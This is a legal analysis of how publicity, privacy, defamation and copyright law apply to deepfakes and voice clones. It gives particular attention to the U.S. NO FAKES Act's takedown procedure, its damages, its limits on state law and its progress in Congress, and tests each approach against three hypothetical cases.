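# Personality Rights and Synthetic Likenesses: Property, Privacy, Defamation and Copyright Compared

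## What synthetic likenesses are and which legal claims they raise

A synthetic likeness is a computer-generated image, video or voice that appears to be a real recording of an identifiable person. Examples include a song in a singer's voice that the singer never sang, and a photograph that puts a neighbour's face on a stranger's naked body. Film studios use the technique to make actors look younger, and people who have lost their speech to illness use it to talk in their own voices again. Others use it to imitate people who never agreed, in order to sell things, humiliate, defraud or mock.

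Someone who finds an unwanted synthetic likeness of themselves can try several bodies of law, most of them much older than the software. Privacy, defamation and copyright law each cover part of the problem, as do personality rights, which let people control uses of their name, face, voice and other marks of identity. Legislators and scholars now argue over whether the best remedy is a property-like right in face and voice. A person could license such a right, enforce it against strangers without proving falsity or insult, and often leave it to heirs. Some would rather extend copyright law. Others want a personal (dignitary) right that protects autonomy and that nobody can sell, or prefer narrower laws against particular harms such as sexual fakes.

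### Definitions

The everyday word "deepfake" comes from the name of a Reddit user who in 2017 circulated pornographic images with real people's faces swapped in. Statutes have since added "digital forgery", "voice clone" and "digital replica", and what these words cover varies from one statute to another. *Deepfakes* (Binker Cosen, Rothman and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings of a Columbia Law School symposium, compares many of these statutes, whose differences determine who can sue.

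The statutes differ most sharply on whether they require deception. Pennsylvania's criminal statute covers a forged likeness only if it would probably lead a reasonable person to think it genuine. Texas's election law goes further and requires that the maker intended to deceive. California's civil statute on sexual fakes requires neither, so the person shown in a realistic image can sue even if every viewer knows it is fake. New York moved towards California's approach in December 2025, when its legislature removed the requirement that a digital replica of a dead performer be likely to deceive the public. A caption reading "made with AI" may therefore defeat a charge under Pennsylvania's statute but not a claim under California's. The legal scholar Jennifer Rothman suggests that drafters choose the stricter wording because they worry that the First Amendment's protection of free speech forbids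 liability for speech without some guilty state of mind, especially in criminal cases.

Definitions differ on whether a computer, or AI in particular, must have made the likeness. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that would create a federal right over digital replicas, covers only "computer-generated, highly realistic" representations, though it does not require that anyone be fooled. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Rothman's working definition of a deepfake covers any image, sound or performance that appears to be an authentic recording of a person but is not, whatever technology was used. It therefore includes a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that circulated in 2019, which was slowed down, without AI, to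 make her seem drunk.

The third difference is whether the laws cover voice. Tennessee added voice to its publicity statute in 2024, with the recording industry in mind. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, covers only visual depictions, so a faked sexual audio recording seems to fall outside it. The European Union's AI Act is broader than the American statutes in another respect, since its definition of "deep fake" includes depictions of objects, places and events as well as people.

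Makena Binker Cosen, a lawyer who contributed to the same volume, would instead define a digital replica as the reusable system that can keep producing a person's voice or face, rather than any one clip. The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs asks users for only ten to thirty seconds of audio, and the resulting model can read out any text. The distinction matters because a court can order a website to delete a clip while the model that made it remains on someone's computer. Most American definitions, including the Senate bill's, describe the output. A few laws also cover the tool, including Tennessee's, which applies to software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness.

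### Consent and deception

Lawmakers have mostly sorted deepfakes by setting, with one statute for elections, another for pornography and a third for entertainment. Rothman thinks this has hidden what matters. She proposes asking, in every setting, whether the person shown agreed and whether the fake leads the public to believe it is an authentic recording. She derives four types of deepfake from the answers.

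Unauthorized deepfakes are the familiar kind of synthetic likeness. "Heart on My Sleeve", a song that spread widely in 2023, imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd so well that listeners took it for a new release. An advertisement for a dental plan used a fake Tom Hanks. Rothman would not ban all unauthorized deepfakes. A fake that deceives nobody and comments on politics or tells a story about historical events may deserve protection, even though its subject never agreed to it.

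Authorized deepfakes are made with the person's agreement. Eminem danced beside a younger digital version of himself in a 2024 music video, and Hanks agreed this time to be de-aged in the film *Here*. When the audience knows what it is watching, Rothman sees no harm for the law to correct, even if another performer loses work. But she would regulate authorized deepfakes that mislead people.

Her most original category is the deceptively authorized deepfake, which a contract or statute permits even though the person never knowingly approved the particular use. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a case in the federal court in New York, two voice actors allege that a software company paid them for recordings it said were for research purposes only, then sold clones of their voices to its customers. Users who click through a platform's terms of service may grant similar rights without noticing, and a parent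 can sign for a child who may have had no say. The label fits some cases better than others. An actor who understands an open-ended licence and sells it for a good price has not approved each later use, but has not been deceived either. The category leaves open how specific consent has to be.

Fictional deepfakes show people who do not exist, such as Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" whose makers presented her to the film industry in 2025. Because the image does not depict an identifiable person, nobody holds a personality right in it, though a performer whom it resembled too closely might have a claim. Rothman still favors action against fictional fakes that pass for real people, to protect the public.

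She divides the harm in a similar way, by who suffers it. The person depicted loses control over their identity and may suffer humiliation, a damaged reputation or lost earnings. Much of this happens whether or not anyone believes the fake. Preminger and Kugler (2024), in *The Right of Publicity Can Save Actors from Deepfake Armageddon*, add that realistic fakes do performers more economic harm than older misuses of photographs did, because a digital double can take the job itself. They cite an alleged proposal by film studios to scan background actors for one day's wage and reuse the scans for ever.

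The public suffers when a fake deceives people. Voters judge a candidate on words the candidate never spoke, shoppers trust an endorsement nobody gave, and courts can rely less on recordings as evidence. Rothman's last group consists of people connected with the person shown. It includes a parent who sees their child in a pornographic fake and, less sympathetically, a record company whose investment in a singer loses value. Rothman does not think all of these losses deserve a legal remedy.

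### From privacy to publicity

The dispute over whether a person's likeness is property began more than a century before deepfakes. In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, published "The Right to Privacy" in the *Harvard Law Review*. They worried about newspaper gossip and about new cameras that could take a portrait without the sitter's cooperation, which left the sitter no contract to enforce. Judges already stopped people from publishing other people's private letters. Warren and Brandeis argued that those decisions really rested on "inviolate personality", not private property, and that the same principle should protect a person's image.

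New York's highest court refused to follow them. A flour company had printed about 25,000 posters with a portrait of a teenager, Abigail Roberson, without asking her. In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902), the judges held by four votes to three that state law contained no right of privacy. Judge Gray, dissenting, would have given her a property right in her own image. The decision was unpopular, and in 1903 the New York legislature made it a crime and a civil wrong to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The voice actors in *Lovo* rely on that statute, which has since been amended to cover voices.

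Georgia's Supreme Court took the opposite course three years after *Roberson*. In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905), it became the first state supreme court to recognise a right of privacy without a statute. The insurance company had run a newspaper advertisement that showed the artist Paolo Pavesich as a prosperous customer, next to a shabby, sickly man who had failed to insure himself. Pavesich had no policy with the company. Rothman reads the judgment as treating control over one's likeness as a matter of both liberty and property. That reading undercuts the account in which privacy came first and property later.

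None of these decisions had settled whether a person could transfer the right to somebody else. The federal appeals court in New York addressed that question in *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953). Haelan had paid baseball players for the exclusive use of their photographs to sell its gum, and its rival Topps obtained pictures of the same players. Topps argued that the players had only a personal right not to have their feelings hurt, so a player's contract with Haelan was just a promise not to sue Haelan and gave the company nothing to enforce against a competitor. The court disagreed. Judge Jerome Frank wrote that, apart from privacy, a man has a right in the publicity value of his photograph and can grant someone the exclusive privilege of publishing it. Frank called this a "right of publicity" and thought it immaterial whether anyone labelled it property.

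After *Haelan*, a company could sue over the use of another person's likeness. American law has since treated the right to control such use both as property and as a matter of personal privacy. Tennessee's statute declares the right to be property and freely assignable, so a person can transfer the right itself, not just license a use of it. Rothman considers California's common-law claim to be simply the old privacy claim under a newer name. German and French law developed from the personal view of the right and treat a person's image chiefly as an aspect of personality.

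Writers also disagree about whom the American right protects. According to *AI and Personality Rights*, a one-page guide from the Washington advocacy group Public Knowledge, such claims exist only in certain states and are not designed for people whose likenesses have no commercial value. Rothman finds that almost every state protects living people in some form, and that most let ordinary people sue. Her account is based on the statutes and cases themselves, and California's history supports it, since legislators there passed the 1971 statute so that people who were not celebrities could collect damages. Public Knowledge is more accurate about what happens in practice, because an unknown person may struggle to prove a financial loss.

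People also disagree about whether the right of publicity should cover films, songs and jokes. Benjamin Sheffner, a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, argues that it should cover only advertising and merchandise. New York's statute fits his view because it is limited to advertising and trade. California's common-law claim is broader, covering use of a person's identity for the defendant's advantage, "commercially or otherwise".

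### Three test cases

This report compares these bodies of law by applying them to the same three invented cases. The cases are not set in a particular country, because the outcome often depends on where the claimant sues.

**Case A.** An anonymous account posts a realistic sexual image of a private person on a social-media platform and labels it as AI-made in the caption. Nobody is selling anything. Classmates, former partners and strangers have made such fakes of ordinary people as well as celebrities. On Rothman's two questions, the person did not consent to the image, but viewers are not deceived because the caption discloses that it is AI-made.

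**Case B.** A company runs an advert narrated in the cloned voice of an actor who earns a living from voice jobs but is not famous. The company made the clone from recordings of the actor's earlier jobs, and the clients who commissioned those recordings own the copyright in them. Here too, the person copied did not consent, but in this case listeners take the voice for a real performance, and the actor has an obvious financial loss, the fee they would have charged.

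**Case C.** A satirist publishes a realistic fake video of a government minister giving a speech that announces an absurd policy. The joke is in what the minister says, and nothing in the picture or sound shows that the video is fake. Many viewers immediately understand that it is satire, but some who see it without context do not. In 2018 the comedian Jordan Peele used a fake video of Barack Obama speaking to warn people about the technology, and Rothman thinks such commentary may deserve protection. She also thinks protection is weakest where a fake is likely to be mistaken for the truth, so it is unclear whether the video in Case C would be protected.

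### The claims available

A person in any of these positions can usually bring several claims at once, and the list of possible claims keeps growing in the United States. Rothman cites Thomas Kadri and Sonja West's count of 122 new deepfake laws between January 2023 and May 2025. The six most important types of claim are described below in simplified terms, and their details vary from place to place.

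| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Right of publicity | Use of the claimant's identity without consent, for the user's advantage (in some states only a commercial one), causing injury | Damages, often with an injunction |
| Personal right to one's image | Publication of a recognisable likeness without consent, where no public interest outweighs the claimant's | Injunction; money for serious violations |
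| Privacy torts | For "false light", the closest fit: wide publicity for a false and highly offensive portrayal, with fault | Damages |
| Defamation | A false statement of fact about the claimant that reaches others and harms the claimant's reputation, usually with fault | Damages |
| Copyright | Ownership of a protected work, and copying from it | Takedown, injunction, damages |
| Intimate-image law | A sexual image of an identifiable person that someone shared, or in some places merely made, without consent | Criminal penalties, removal by platforms, sometimes damages |

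Rothman's two questions matter more to some claims in the table than to others. Publicity, image and intimate-image claims depend mainly on consent, so a truthful label does not defeat them. Defamation and false light depend on falsehood. Copyright claims depend instead on who owns the recording, and in Case B the actor does not own it.

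## The case for a property right in voice and appearance

The actor in Case B has few good claims under older law. The actor's clients own the copyright in the recordings the company cloned. The advert makes no false statement that would damage the actor's reputation, and the actor has no contract with the company. If the law treated a person's voice as property, the actor could sue anyway, because the company used the voice without permission.

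María Elvira Salazar, a Republican who sponsors the NO FAKES Act in the House, sums up the idea as "you own your identity" in Ripon Advance's *Updated NO FAKES Act proposed by Salazar, Blackburn*. The bill's main sponsors in the Senate are Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where much of the country's music industry is based. Record companies and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support the bill.

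### What ownership would add

Supporters want people to be able to sue over their likenesses roughly as a landowner can sue a trespasser, without having to prove that the defendant lied or gave offence. The person shown would have to prove that somebody made a realistic replica of them public without their consent, and usually that whoever did so knew there was no consent. The victim in Case A could therefore sue over an image that deceived nobody. The person would not have to be famous. In a statement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), Coons said that everyone deserves to own their voice and likeness, "no matter if you're Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington".

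The United Kingdom has no such right, so people there have to rely on other legal protections, which the international law firm CMS describes in *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026). Performers' rights attach to the recording of a performance, so they may not cover new speech in a cloned voice. Passing off, a claim that stops traders from falsely implying a connection with someone, requires commercial goodwill, which lesser-known performers rarely have. In March 2026 the British government said it would explore options including a new right over digital replicas.

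A statute can also set minimum damages, so that people can recover money without proving a financial loss. Most people could not prove one, because nobody would have paid to use their face.

The maker of a fake is often anonymous or abroad, but the platform that hosts it can delete it in seconds. Section 230, a federal statute, shields American platforms from most claims over what their users post, with an exception for intellectual property. The NO FAKES Act is written to count as an intellectual property law so that this exception applies. In *Bipartisan Legislation Combating Harmful AI Deepfakes Earns Substantial Backing from Multiple Sectors*, the RIAA, the record companies' trade body, expects fewer lawsuits under the bill because a platform that promptly removes a fake would avoid liability.

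Finally, ownership gives people something to license. A studio that pays an actor for a digital double gets little for its money if a rival can copy the same face for free. Haelan had this problem with the baseball players. SAG-AFTRA's members went on strike in 2023 partly to secure requirements for consent and pay when digital replicas are used, but a union contract binds only the companies that sign it, while a property right would bind the others too. The NO FAKES Act also leaves room for union bargaining, since its limits on the length and wording of licences do not apply where a collective agreement covers digital replicas.

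The bill has unusually wide support. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office lists endorsements from Disney, the three big record companies, YouTube, TikTok, OpenAI and RAINN, an organisation that supports survivors of sexual violence, among others. The list also includes the Motion Picture Association, although the association's lawyer Benjamin Sheffner has argued that the right of publicity should cover only advertising and merchandise. The association may support the bill because it contains exceptions for films and limits new state laws.

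Some of the evidence that the public and officials support a property right is weaker. RIAA reports that 92% of consumers worry about the impact of deepfakes, but someone with that worry might equally want a criminal law. In the passage RIAA quotes in support, the White House asks Congress to consider protecting people from unauthorised replicas, but does not ask for a property right.

### The Copyright Office's narrower proposal

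The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, had already considered the question in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1: Digital Replicas*, published in July 2024. It found that existing laws left too many gaps and recommended a new federal right for all individuals, whether or not their identities had commercial value. People would be liable for knowingly distributing an unauthorised replica, even without selling anything, but not for merely making one. The Office also recommended fixed damages and said that platforms that remove replicas after notice should be protected from liability.

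The Office agreed with supporters of a property right on all of this, but disagreed about whether people should be able to sell the right. Under a full property model, such as Tennessee's, an owner can assign the right outright, and an actor who did so at twenty would have no say over digital versions of their face at forty. The Office would have allowed licences of limited length, but no assignments. Its recommendation covered people during their lifetimes and left Congress to decide whether to protect the dead. It also advised against overriding state publicity laws, and it declined to recommend any protection for an artist's style because it thought copyright and other existing laws already offered some.

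The 2026 bill calls the right "a property right" but follows the Office in not allowing a living person to transfer it. The committee also added wording to stop creditors from taking it in bankruptcy. In these respects the right is like a pension that its owner can draw on but not sell. After the owner dies, the right is closer to ordinary property, because heirs can inherit and transfer it.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act and other state laws

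While Congress debated, states wrote their own laws. The legal blog Byte Back counts eight states with statutes specifically on AI-generated replicas: Arkansas, California, Illinois, Montana, New York, Tennessee, Utah and Washington. Some statutes mainly protect performers, celebrities or the dead, while others protect any identifiable person.

Tennessee passed the first of these laws, the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024, or ELVIS Act. It extended the state's existing property right to voices and lets people sue over tools whose primary purpose is to copy a particular person without consent. The operator of a website that offered an unauthorised clone of one singer's voice would be liable even if users made all the songs. A general voice-cloning program would probably not meet the test, because its primary purpose is not to produce one identifiable person's voice.

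The ELVIS Act protects record companies as well as singers. ArcaMax reports that it includes a section for labels with recording artists under contract, and that the Coons bill has a similar one. A label that has spent heavily on a singer can lose sales to a convincing imitation, so it has a reason to sue even when the singer does not want to.

State laws are awkward for anything that crosses state lines, as nearly everything online does. An advert that uses an altered recording of a customer's voice can be lawful in one state and unlawful in another. Supporters of the federal bill rely heavily on this point.

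### What the NO FAKES Act covers and who could sue

The Judiciary Committee replaced the bill's original text with an amended version, which the U.S. Senate printed on 24 June 2026. The amended text covers new, computer-generated, highly realistic representations that people can readily identify as the voice or visual likeness of someone who did not actually perform or appear in them. It also covers recordings of real performances altered so much that the change affects the performance's "fundamental character". It excludes ordinary sampling, remixing and remastering that the copyright owner has authorised.

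The right belongs to every human being, living or dead. Nobody has to register it or to have earned money from their likeness. A person who acquires the right to authorise replicas, by licence or inheritance, is also a right holder and can sue. A child's parent or guardian can sue too.

A record company can sue in its own right over an unauthorised replica of a recording artist if it has an exclusive contract with the artist or an exclusive licence to distribute the artist's recordings. The text does not require the company to get the artist's agreement first, so a label could apparently sue a fan over a cloned-voice tribute that the singer liked but had never authorised. This is hard to reconcile with the slogan that people own their identities, though it fits the labels' argument that they too lose money.

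Fame still matters in one situation, when a company generates an imaginary person who happens to look like somebody real. If the resemblance is purely coincidental, only someone who has public recognition and whose likeness has commercial value could sue. The provision spares companies from claims by strangers they have never heard of, but it gives well-known people a little more protection than everyone else.

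### Liability for makers, platforms and tools

The bill makes people liable for making a replica available to the public, for example by displaying, distributing or transmitting it. The amended text does not prohibit production alone, although Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, writes that companies could be liable if they "produce or distribute" a replica. Someone who makes a fake of a colleague and keeps it on their own computer would not violate the bill.

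The other main condition is knowledge, and the test depends on the defendant. An ordinary person or company is liable only if they actually know that the material is an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoid finding out. A viewer who shares a fake clip believing it is real is therefore not liable. Neither is a person or company that takes the material down as soon as feasible after learning that it is an unauthorised replica. An advertiser that bought a voice track from an agency, believing that the actor had agreed, could avoid liability by withdrawing the advert promptly after learning otherwise.

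A platform for user uploads, such as a video-sharing site, becomes liable only after it receives a valid notice or a court order, or deliberately avoids receiving one. News coverage of a fake or complaints in the comments would not be enough. Search engines, app stores and cloud storage companies can register to come under the same rule. Those that do not register are liable under the ordinary test of actual knowledge. Companies that merely provide internet access are exempt.

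The provision on tools resembles Tennessee's. It covers a product or service that is primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. A company that advertised its program as a way to make a named singer perform any lyrics would be at risk. The provision does not cover general-purpose voice cloners, and the bill expressly provides that offering one does not make the maker liable for replicas that others publish. This probably helps to explain OpenAI's endorsement, and it means that the right hardly reaches the most widely used software.

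### Notice and counter-notice

To get a replica removed, the person shown or their representative sends a notice to the platform's registered agent for complaints. The notice must identify the person and the material, give the material's location, and include a signature and contact details. The sender must also state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and is not covered by any of the bill's exceptions for speech, such as satire and news. No court is involved at this stage, and the sender does not need a lawyer.

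To keep its protection from liability, the platform must then remove the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". The bill sets no deadline in hours or days. A platform for user uploads must also remove later uploads that match the first one's digital fingerprint, an identifier computed from that particular file, so the victim does not have to report the same clip each time someone reposts it.

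The fingerprint rule applies only to copies that users upload after the platform has processed the notice, so the victim apparently has to list the copies that are already up. A new fake of the same person would not match, because the bill defines a fingerprint as unique to one piece of material. Someone with a trained model of a voice can produce another clip in a minute, and the victim must then send another notice.

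The 2026 bill is the first version that lets users contest the removal of material they posted, according to *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, by the law firm Manatt. The procedure follows the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law that governs copyright takedowns, but is more demanding. The user must sign by hand in front of a notary, whereas the DMCA accepts an electronic signature. They must also give an address, telephone number and email address, accept the authority of a federal court, and explain under penalty of perjury why the removal was a mistake, for instance because the person shown agreed to the video or because it is satire.

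After receiving a valid counter-notice, the platform may restore the material but does not have to. Before restoring it, the platform must send the complainant a copy of the counter-notice and wait at least 14 days. If the complainant sues during that time, the material stays down. Donaldson writes that the platform restores the content if nobody sues within 14 days, which makes restoration sound automatic, and CMS wrongly presents the 14-day minimum wait as a deadline.

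Anyone who knowingly misrepresents an important fact in a notice or counter-notice owes the injured party $25,000, or that party's actual losses and legal costs if these are higher. Failing to consider the question in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. The penalty should deter some careless complaints, but a user has to sue to collect it.

### Damages

A successful claimant receives either a fixed sum or their actual losses plus the defendant's profits, whichever is greater. In the amended text, the fixed sum depends on who the defendant is.

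| Defendant | For each work that contains an unauthorised replica | For each unlawful tool |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| A company or other body that is not an online service | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to follow the notice rules | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| An online service that made no such effort | $5,000 for each display, copy, transmission or instance made available, up to $750,000 | $750,000 |

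The last row has attracted the most attention, but some summaries, including CMS's, omit its condition. If a platform makes no good-faith effort to follow the rules and leaves up 40 copies of one fake video after a valid notice, it owes 40 × $5,000, or $200,000, counting only the copies. It reaches the $750,000 cap at 150 copies, and further copies add nothing to the amount owed. The $200,000 figure could be higher because displays and transmissions also count. If a court treated every viewing as a separate display, a single copy viewed 150 times would reach the cap.

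A platform that had made a good-faith effort but still lost the case would owe a fixed $25,000 per work, whether it had hosted 40 copies or 200. That is one-thirtieth of the cap, so a large platform has a strong reason to set up a complaints system. A platform that takes user uploads must also register its agent. If it does not do so within 90 days of the rules taking effect, courts will presume that it made no good-faith effort.

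The amended text also limits a platform's liability to the claimant's actual losses if the platform has registered an agent and reasonably but wrongly believes that a disputed item is not a digital replica. This limit would cover a platform that mistook a fake for a genuine recording, but not one that recognised a fake and wrongly judged it to be satire.

Courts can also order a defendant to stop and add punitive damages if the defendant acted with malice or fraud or knew the conduct was illegal. They must award legal fees to a claimant who wins, but a defendant who wins gets fees only if the claimant sued in bad faith. Claimants have three years to sue from when they discovered the violation or should have discovered it.

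### Which state laws would survive

The amended bill would leave more state law in place than RIAA's claim that it would create "one national rule" suggests. It would displace only state-law claims over digital replicas in expressive works, a category that the bill does not define but that presumably includes films and songs. Even for those works, it would preserve any digital-replica claim that already existed under state law on 2 January 2025. State statutes on sexually explicit and election-related replicas would survive no matter when the state passed them.

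Donaldson and Byte Back agree that the ELVIS Act would survive, since it dates from 2024. Later laws are less certain to survive. Byte Back regards New York's December 2025 statute on synthetic performers as a closer question, because it requires advertisers to disclose that a performer is artificial but gives nobody control over a likeness. In the same month, New York also dropped the deception requirement for replicas of dead performers. The original claim predates the cutoff and the amendment came after it, so a court would have to decide which version Congress had preserved.

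A company that operates nationally would therefore still have to check the older state laws, but it would gain some assurance that states could not add many new ones.

### Progress in Congress

The sponsors introduced the current bill on 20 May 2026, as S. 4591 in the Senate and H.R. 8915 in the House. Manatt counts it as the fourth version in about three years, after a 2023 draft and bills in 2024 and 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June. Donaldson notes that some senators still doubted whether it protected legitimate speech but agreed to work with the sponsors as it moved to the Senate floor. The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up its version by 22 June.

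On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but fails if one senator objects, and Ted Cruz objected. He had voted for the bill in committee, but Raw Story, citing Politico, reports that he now thought it might apply to satire from The Onion and the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares. Coons replied that the bill had been through hearings and committee amendments and was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Blackburn had also hoped to pass it as part of a larger package on AI and children's safety, but Cruz told Trump over the summer that the package had no realistic path through the Senate.

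An objection of this kind does not defeat a bill, and Senate leaders can still schedule a debate and a vote. But the bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. It would take effect 180 days after becoming law.

### Whether a market right serves only celebrities

Critics commonly object that property rights in likeness mainly help people whose likenesses are worth money. Public Knowledge similarly says that publicity claims are not designed for people without commercial value. If a court awards the market price of a face, a schoolteacher might receive nothing for a misuse that would earn a film star a large sum.

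Supporters answer that the schoolteacher would not have to prove a market price, because the statute sets damages of at least $5,000 for each work. Ten different fakes by the same person would come to at least $50,000, and the court would add legal fees. Coons also appeals to ordinary people with his example of the eighth grader. He also used it in a statement from Representative Madeleine Dean's office, with Tom Hanks in place of Taylor Swift.

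This is a good answer to the complaint about proof, but the film star would still do better. The fixed sums are minimums, so someone who can prove larger losses, or large profits by the defendant, recovers those. Stars also have agents and lawyers to search for fakes and send notices. The schoolteacher has to find the fakes alone, and a lawyer may hesitate to take a $5,000 case against a defendant who may have no money, even if legal fees are recoverable. For most people the notice procedure would probably be worth more than the damages, since it is free and does not require them to find the maker. Intimate-image law already offers a similar procedure for sexual fakes, so the bill would add most for people depicted in non-sexual ones.

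### The three test cases under the bill

**Case A.** The sexual fake is a realistic replica published without consent, and the account holder knows that. The caption is no defence, because the bill rules out defences based on a disclaimer or an AI label. Its exceptions for satire, news and similar speech do not apply to sexually explicit conduct. The victim could send the platform a notice to have the image removed, along with later uploads of the same file. The platform owes nothing if it acts promptly. A successful suit against the maker would bring at least $5,000 and legal fees, but the victim would first have to identify the maker, using a subpoena that the bill provides.

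**Case B.** The bill suits this case best. The company made the clone itself, so it can hardly deny knowing that the actor had not agreed. It would owe either $25,000 for the advert or the actor's lost fee plus the profits attributable to the voice, whichever is greater. The clients' copyright in the old recordings would not protect the company, because the advert is new speech, not a remix of what the actor recorded.

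The actor could still have trouble meeting the bill's requirement that the voice be "readily identifiable" as theirs, because the bill does not specify who must be able to identify it. The actor's colleagues might recognize the voice at once when the general public would not. The bill also imposes no liability for conduct covered by a contract signed before the bill became law. An actor who once gave a client unlimited rights to reuse their voice might find that the company had bought those rights from the client.

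**Case C.** The minister did not consent to the video, and it is realistic enough to count as a replica. The outcome therefore depends on the exception for satire, which is uncertain where some viewers take the speech for real. Until that is settled, the procedure favours the minister. A notice alone is enough to make a cautious platform take the video down, although the minister risks the $25,000 penalty for ignoring the exception. The satirist must then find a notary, give the minister a home or business address, and wait at least two weeks, and the platform may still decide not to restore the video. Leaving the video up is riskier for the platform, since a reasonable but mistaken belief that it was satire would not reduce the damages.

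## The case for using copyright law

The NO FAKES Act takes its notice procedure from the DMCA, which already lets copyright owners get platforms to remove uploads without going to court. Victims of sexual fakes have noticed this advantage. University of Michigan researchers found that X acted on copyright complaints about such fakes but ignored reports of non-consensual nudity.

Many synthetic likenesses copy photographs or recordings that copyright already protects, so the owners of that material can sometimes object. Denmark's government wants to go further by adding a right over a person's face and voice to the country's Copyright Act. The bill would ban people from sharing certain imitations. It does not treat a face as a copyrighted work, although headlines such as Tech Policy Press' *Denmark leads EU push to copyright faces in fight against deepfakes* suggest that Danes would own the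 copyright in their faces.

### Who owns a picture or a recording

Copyright initially belongs to whoever creates a work. The US Supreme Court applied that rule to photographs in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), a dispute over a studio portrait of Oscar Wilde. The Court treated the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, as the author because he had arranged the pose, costume and light. The copyright in a picture therefore usually belongs to the photographer or the photographer's employer, and usually not to the person in it. Danish law gives photographers a similar right, according to the culture ministry's *Proposal for Act amending the Copyright Act*, a draft bill of July 2025 with explanatory notes. But a Danish photographer who takes a portrait on commission cannot publish it without the customer's consent.

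Copyright does not cover a voice itself. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a case about an advert in which another singer imitated Bette Midler, a federal appeals court explained that the sounds of a voice "are not 'fixed'", meaning they are not captured in a lasting form. A recording is fixed and has an owner, often a record company or a client, but American copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds, and the statute lets other people record imitations. A voice clone reading a new script produces new sounds, so the owner of the old recordings could object, at most, to the copying done to make the clone.

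Rothman (2024), in *Copyrighting People*, explains why American copyright does not cover people themselves. The Constitution lets Congress protect the "Writings" of "Authors", and a person is not something an author wrote. The Copyright Act requires a work to be original, meaning that it came from an author's mind, and fixed, whereas a living person moves and changes. Congress also grants copyright to encourage people to create things for the public to enjoy, but people have faces without that encouragement. Rothman concludes that a federal law protecting voices and likenesses under the copyright clause might be unconstitutional, and that Congress would have to rely on another power, such as its power over interstate commerce.

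### Garcia v. Google

The actress Cindy Lee Garcia tried to get around these rules by claiming copyright in her own performance. She had taken a small part in what she believed was an adventure film. The producer instead used about five seconds of her in *Innocence of Muslims*, an anti-Islamic video that appeared on YouTube in 2012, and dubbed over her lines so that she seemed to insult the Prophet Muhammad. She received death threats. Google, which owns YouTube, refused to take the video down.

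In 2014 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled two to one for Garcia and ordered Google to remove the film. A larger panel of the same court reversed that decision in *Garcia v. Google* (2015). It held that she probably had no copyright in her performance, because the film was a single work and the producer's crew, not Garcia, had recorded it. If every actor owned a separate copyright, any extra in a crowd scene could block a film's release. The judges accepted that she had suffered badly, but thought copyright law was not meant to protect people from threats or humiliation.

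The dubbing of Garcia's performance was much like a deepfake because it made her appear to say words she had never spoken. The decision suggests that actors have no copyright claim in the United States when someone takes their face from a film, however damaging the result. But Garcia's lawsuit kept the video off YouTube for more than a year, which shows why people keep trying copyright.

### When a selfie helps

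People who photograph themselves own the copyright in the picture. If someone turns a woman's selfie into a sexual fake, the fake adapts her photograph, and she can send a DMCA notice as the copyright owner. She does not have to show that the fake deceived anyone or that her likeness is worth money. She can send the notice without registering the copyright, although American law requires her to register before she sues.

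Owning the copyright in a selfie does not help someone if the fake does not copy that selfie. If a friend took the copied photograph, the friend would have to complain, as the copyright owner. Image generators can also learn a face from dozens of pictures and produce a new picture that does not copy any of them closely enough to infringe.

According to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, has described how somebody turned a picture from her online profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She had taken the picture herself, so she probably already had a copyright claim, unless the video qualified as parody. If her press officer had taken it, she would have suffered the same intrusion but had no such claim.

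### How copyright can defeat a publicity claim

Copyright can also work against the person depicted. The US Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright and concern the same subject matter, a rule called preemption. Rothman notes that courts have placed names, voices and likenesses outside copyright's subject matter, which is why Midler could sue under California law. Performers do worse when the defendant used an actual recording with its owner's permission. In *Laws v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2006), the singer Debra Laws objected to a sample of her voice in a Jennifer Lopez song. The label that controlled her recording had licensed the sample, and the court held that copyright law preempted her publicity claim.

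A company might gain more control if it could own the copyright in a digital double. The visual effects company Metaphysic has applied to the Copyright Office to register a digital replica of its founder, and proposes to do the same for clients, who include Tom Hanks and Octavia Spencer. It says this would let performers keep control of their identities. Rothman thinks it could have the opposite effect, because people can sell copyrights almost without restriction. Two accurate recordings of the same person will also look alike, so the owner of one may accuse the maker of the other of copying. An actor who had signed away the copyright in a digital double could conceivably face that accusation over a new performance.

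Rothman could accept a role for copyright in governing replicas if lawmakers first gave the people shown in copyrighted works more say and restricted transfers. Otherwise, she argues, courts should enforce copyright's existing boundaries more strictly and keep it from covering a person's identity.

### Progress of the Danish bill

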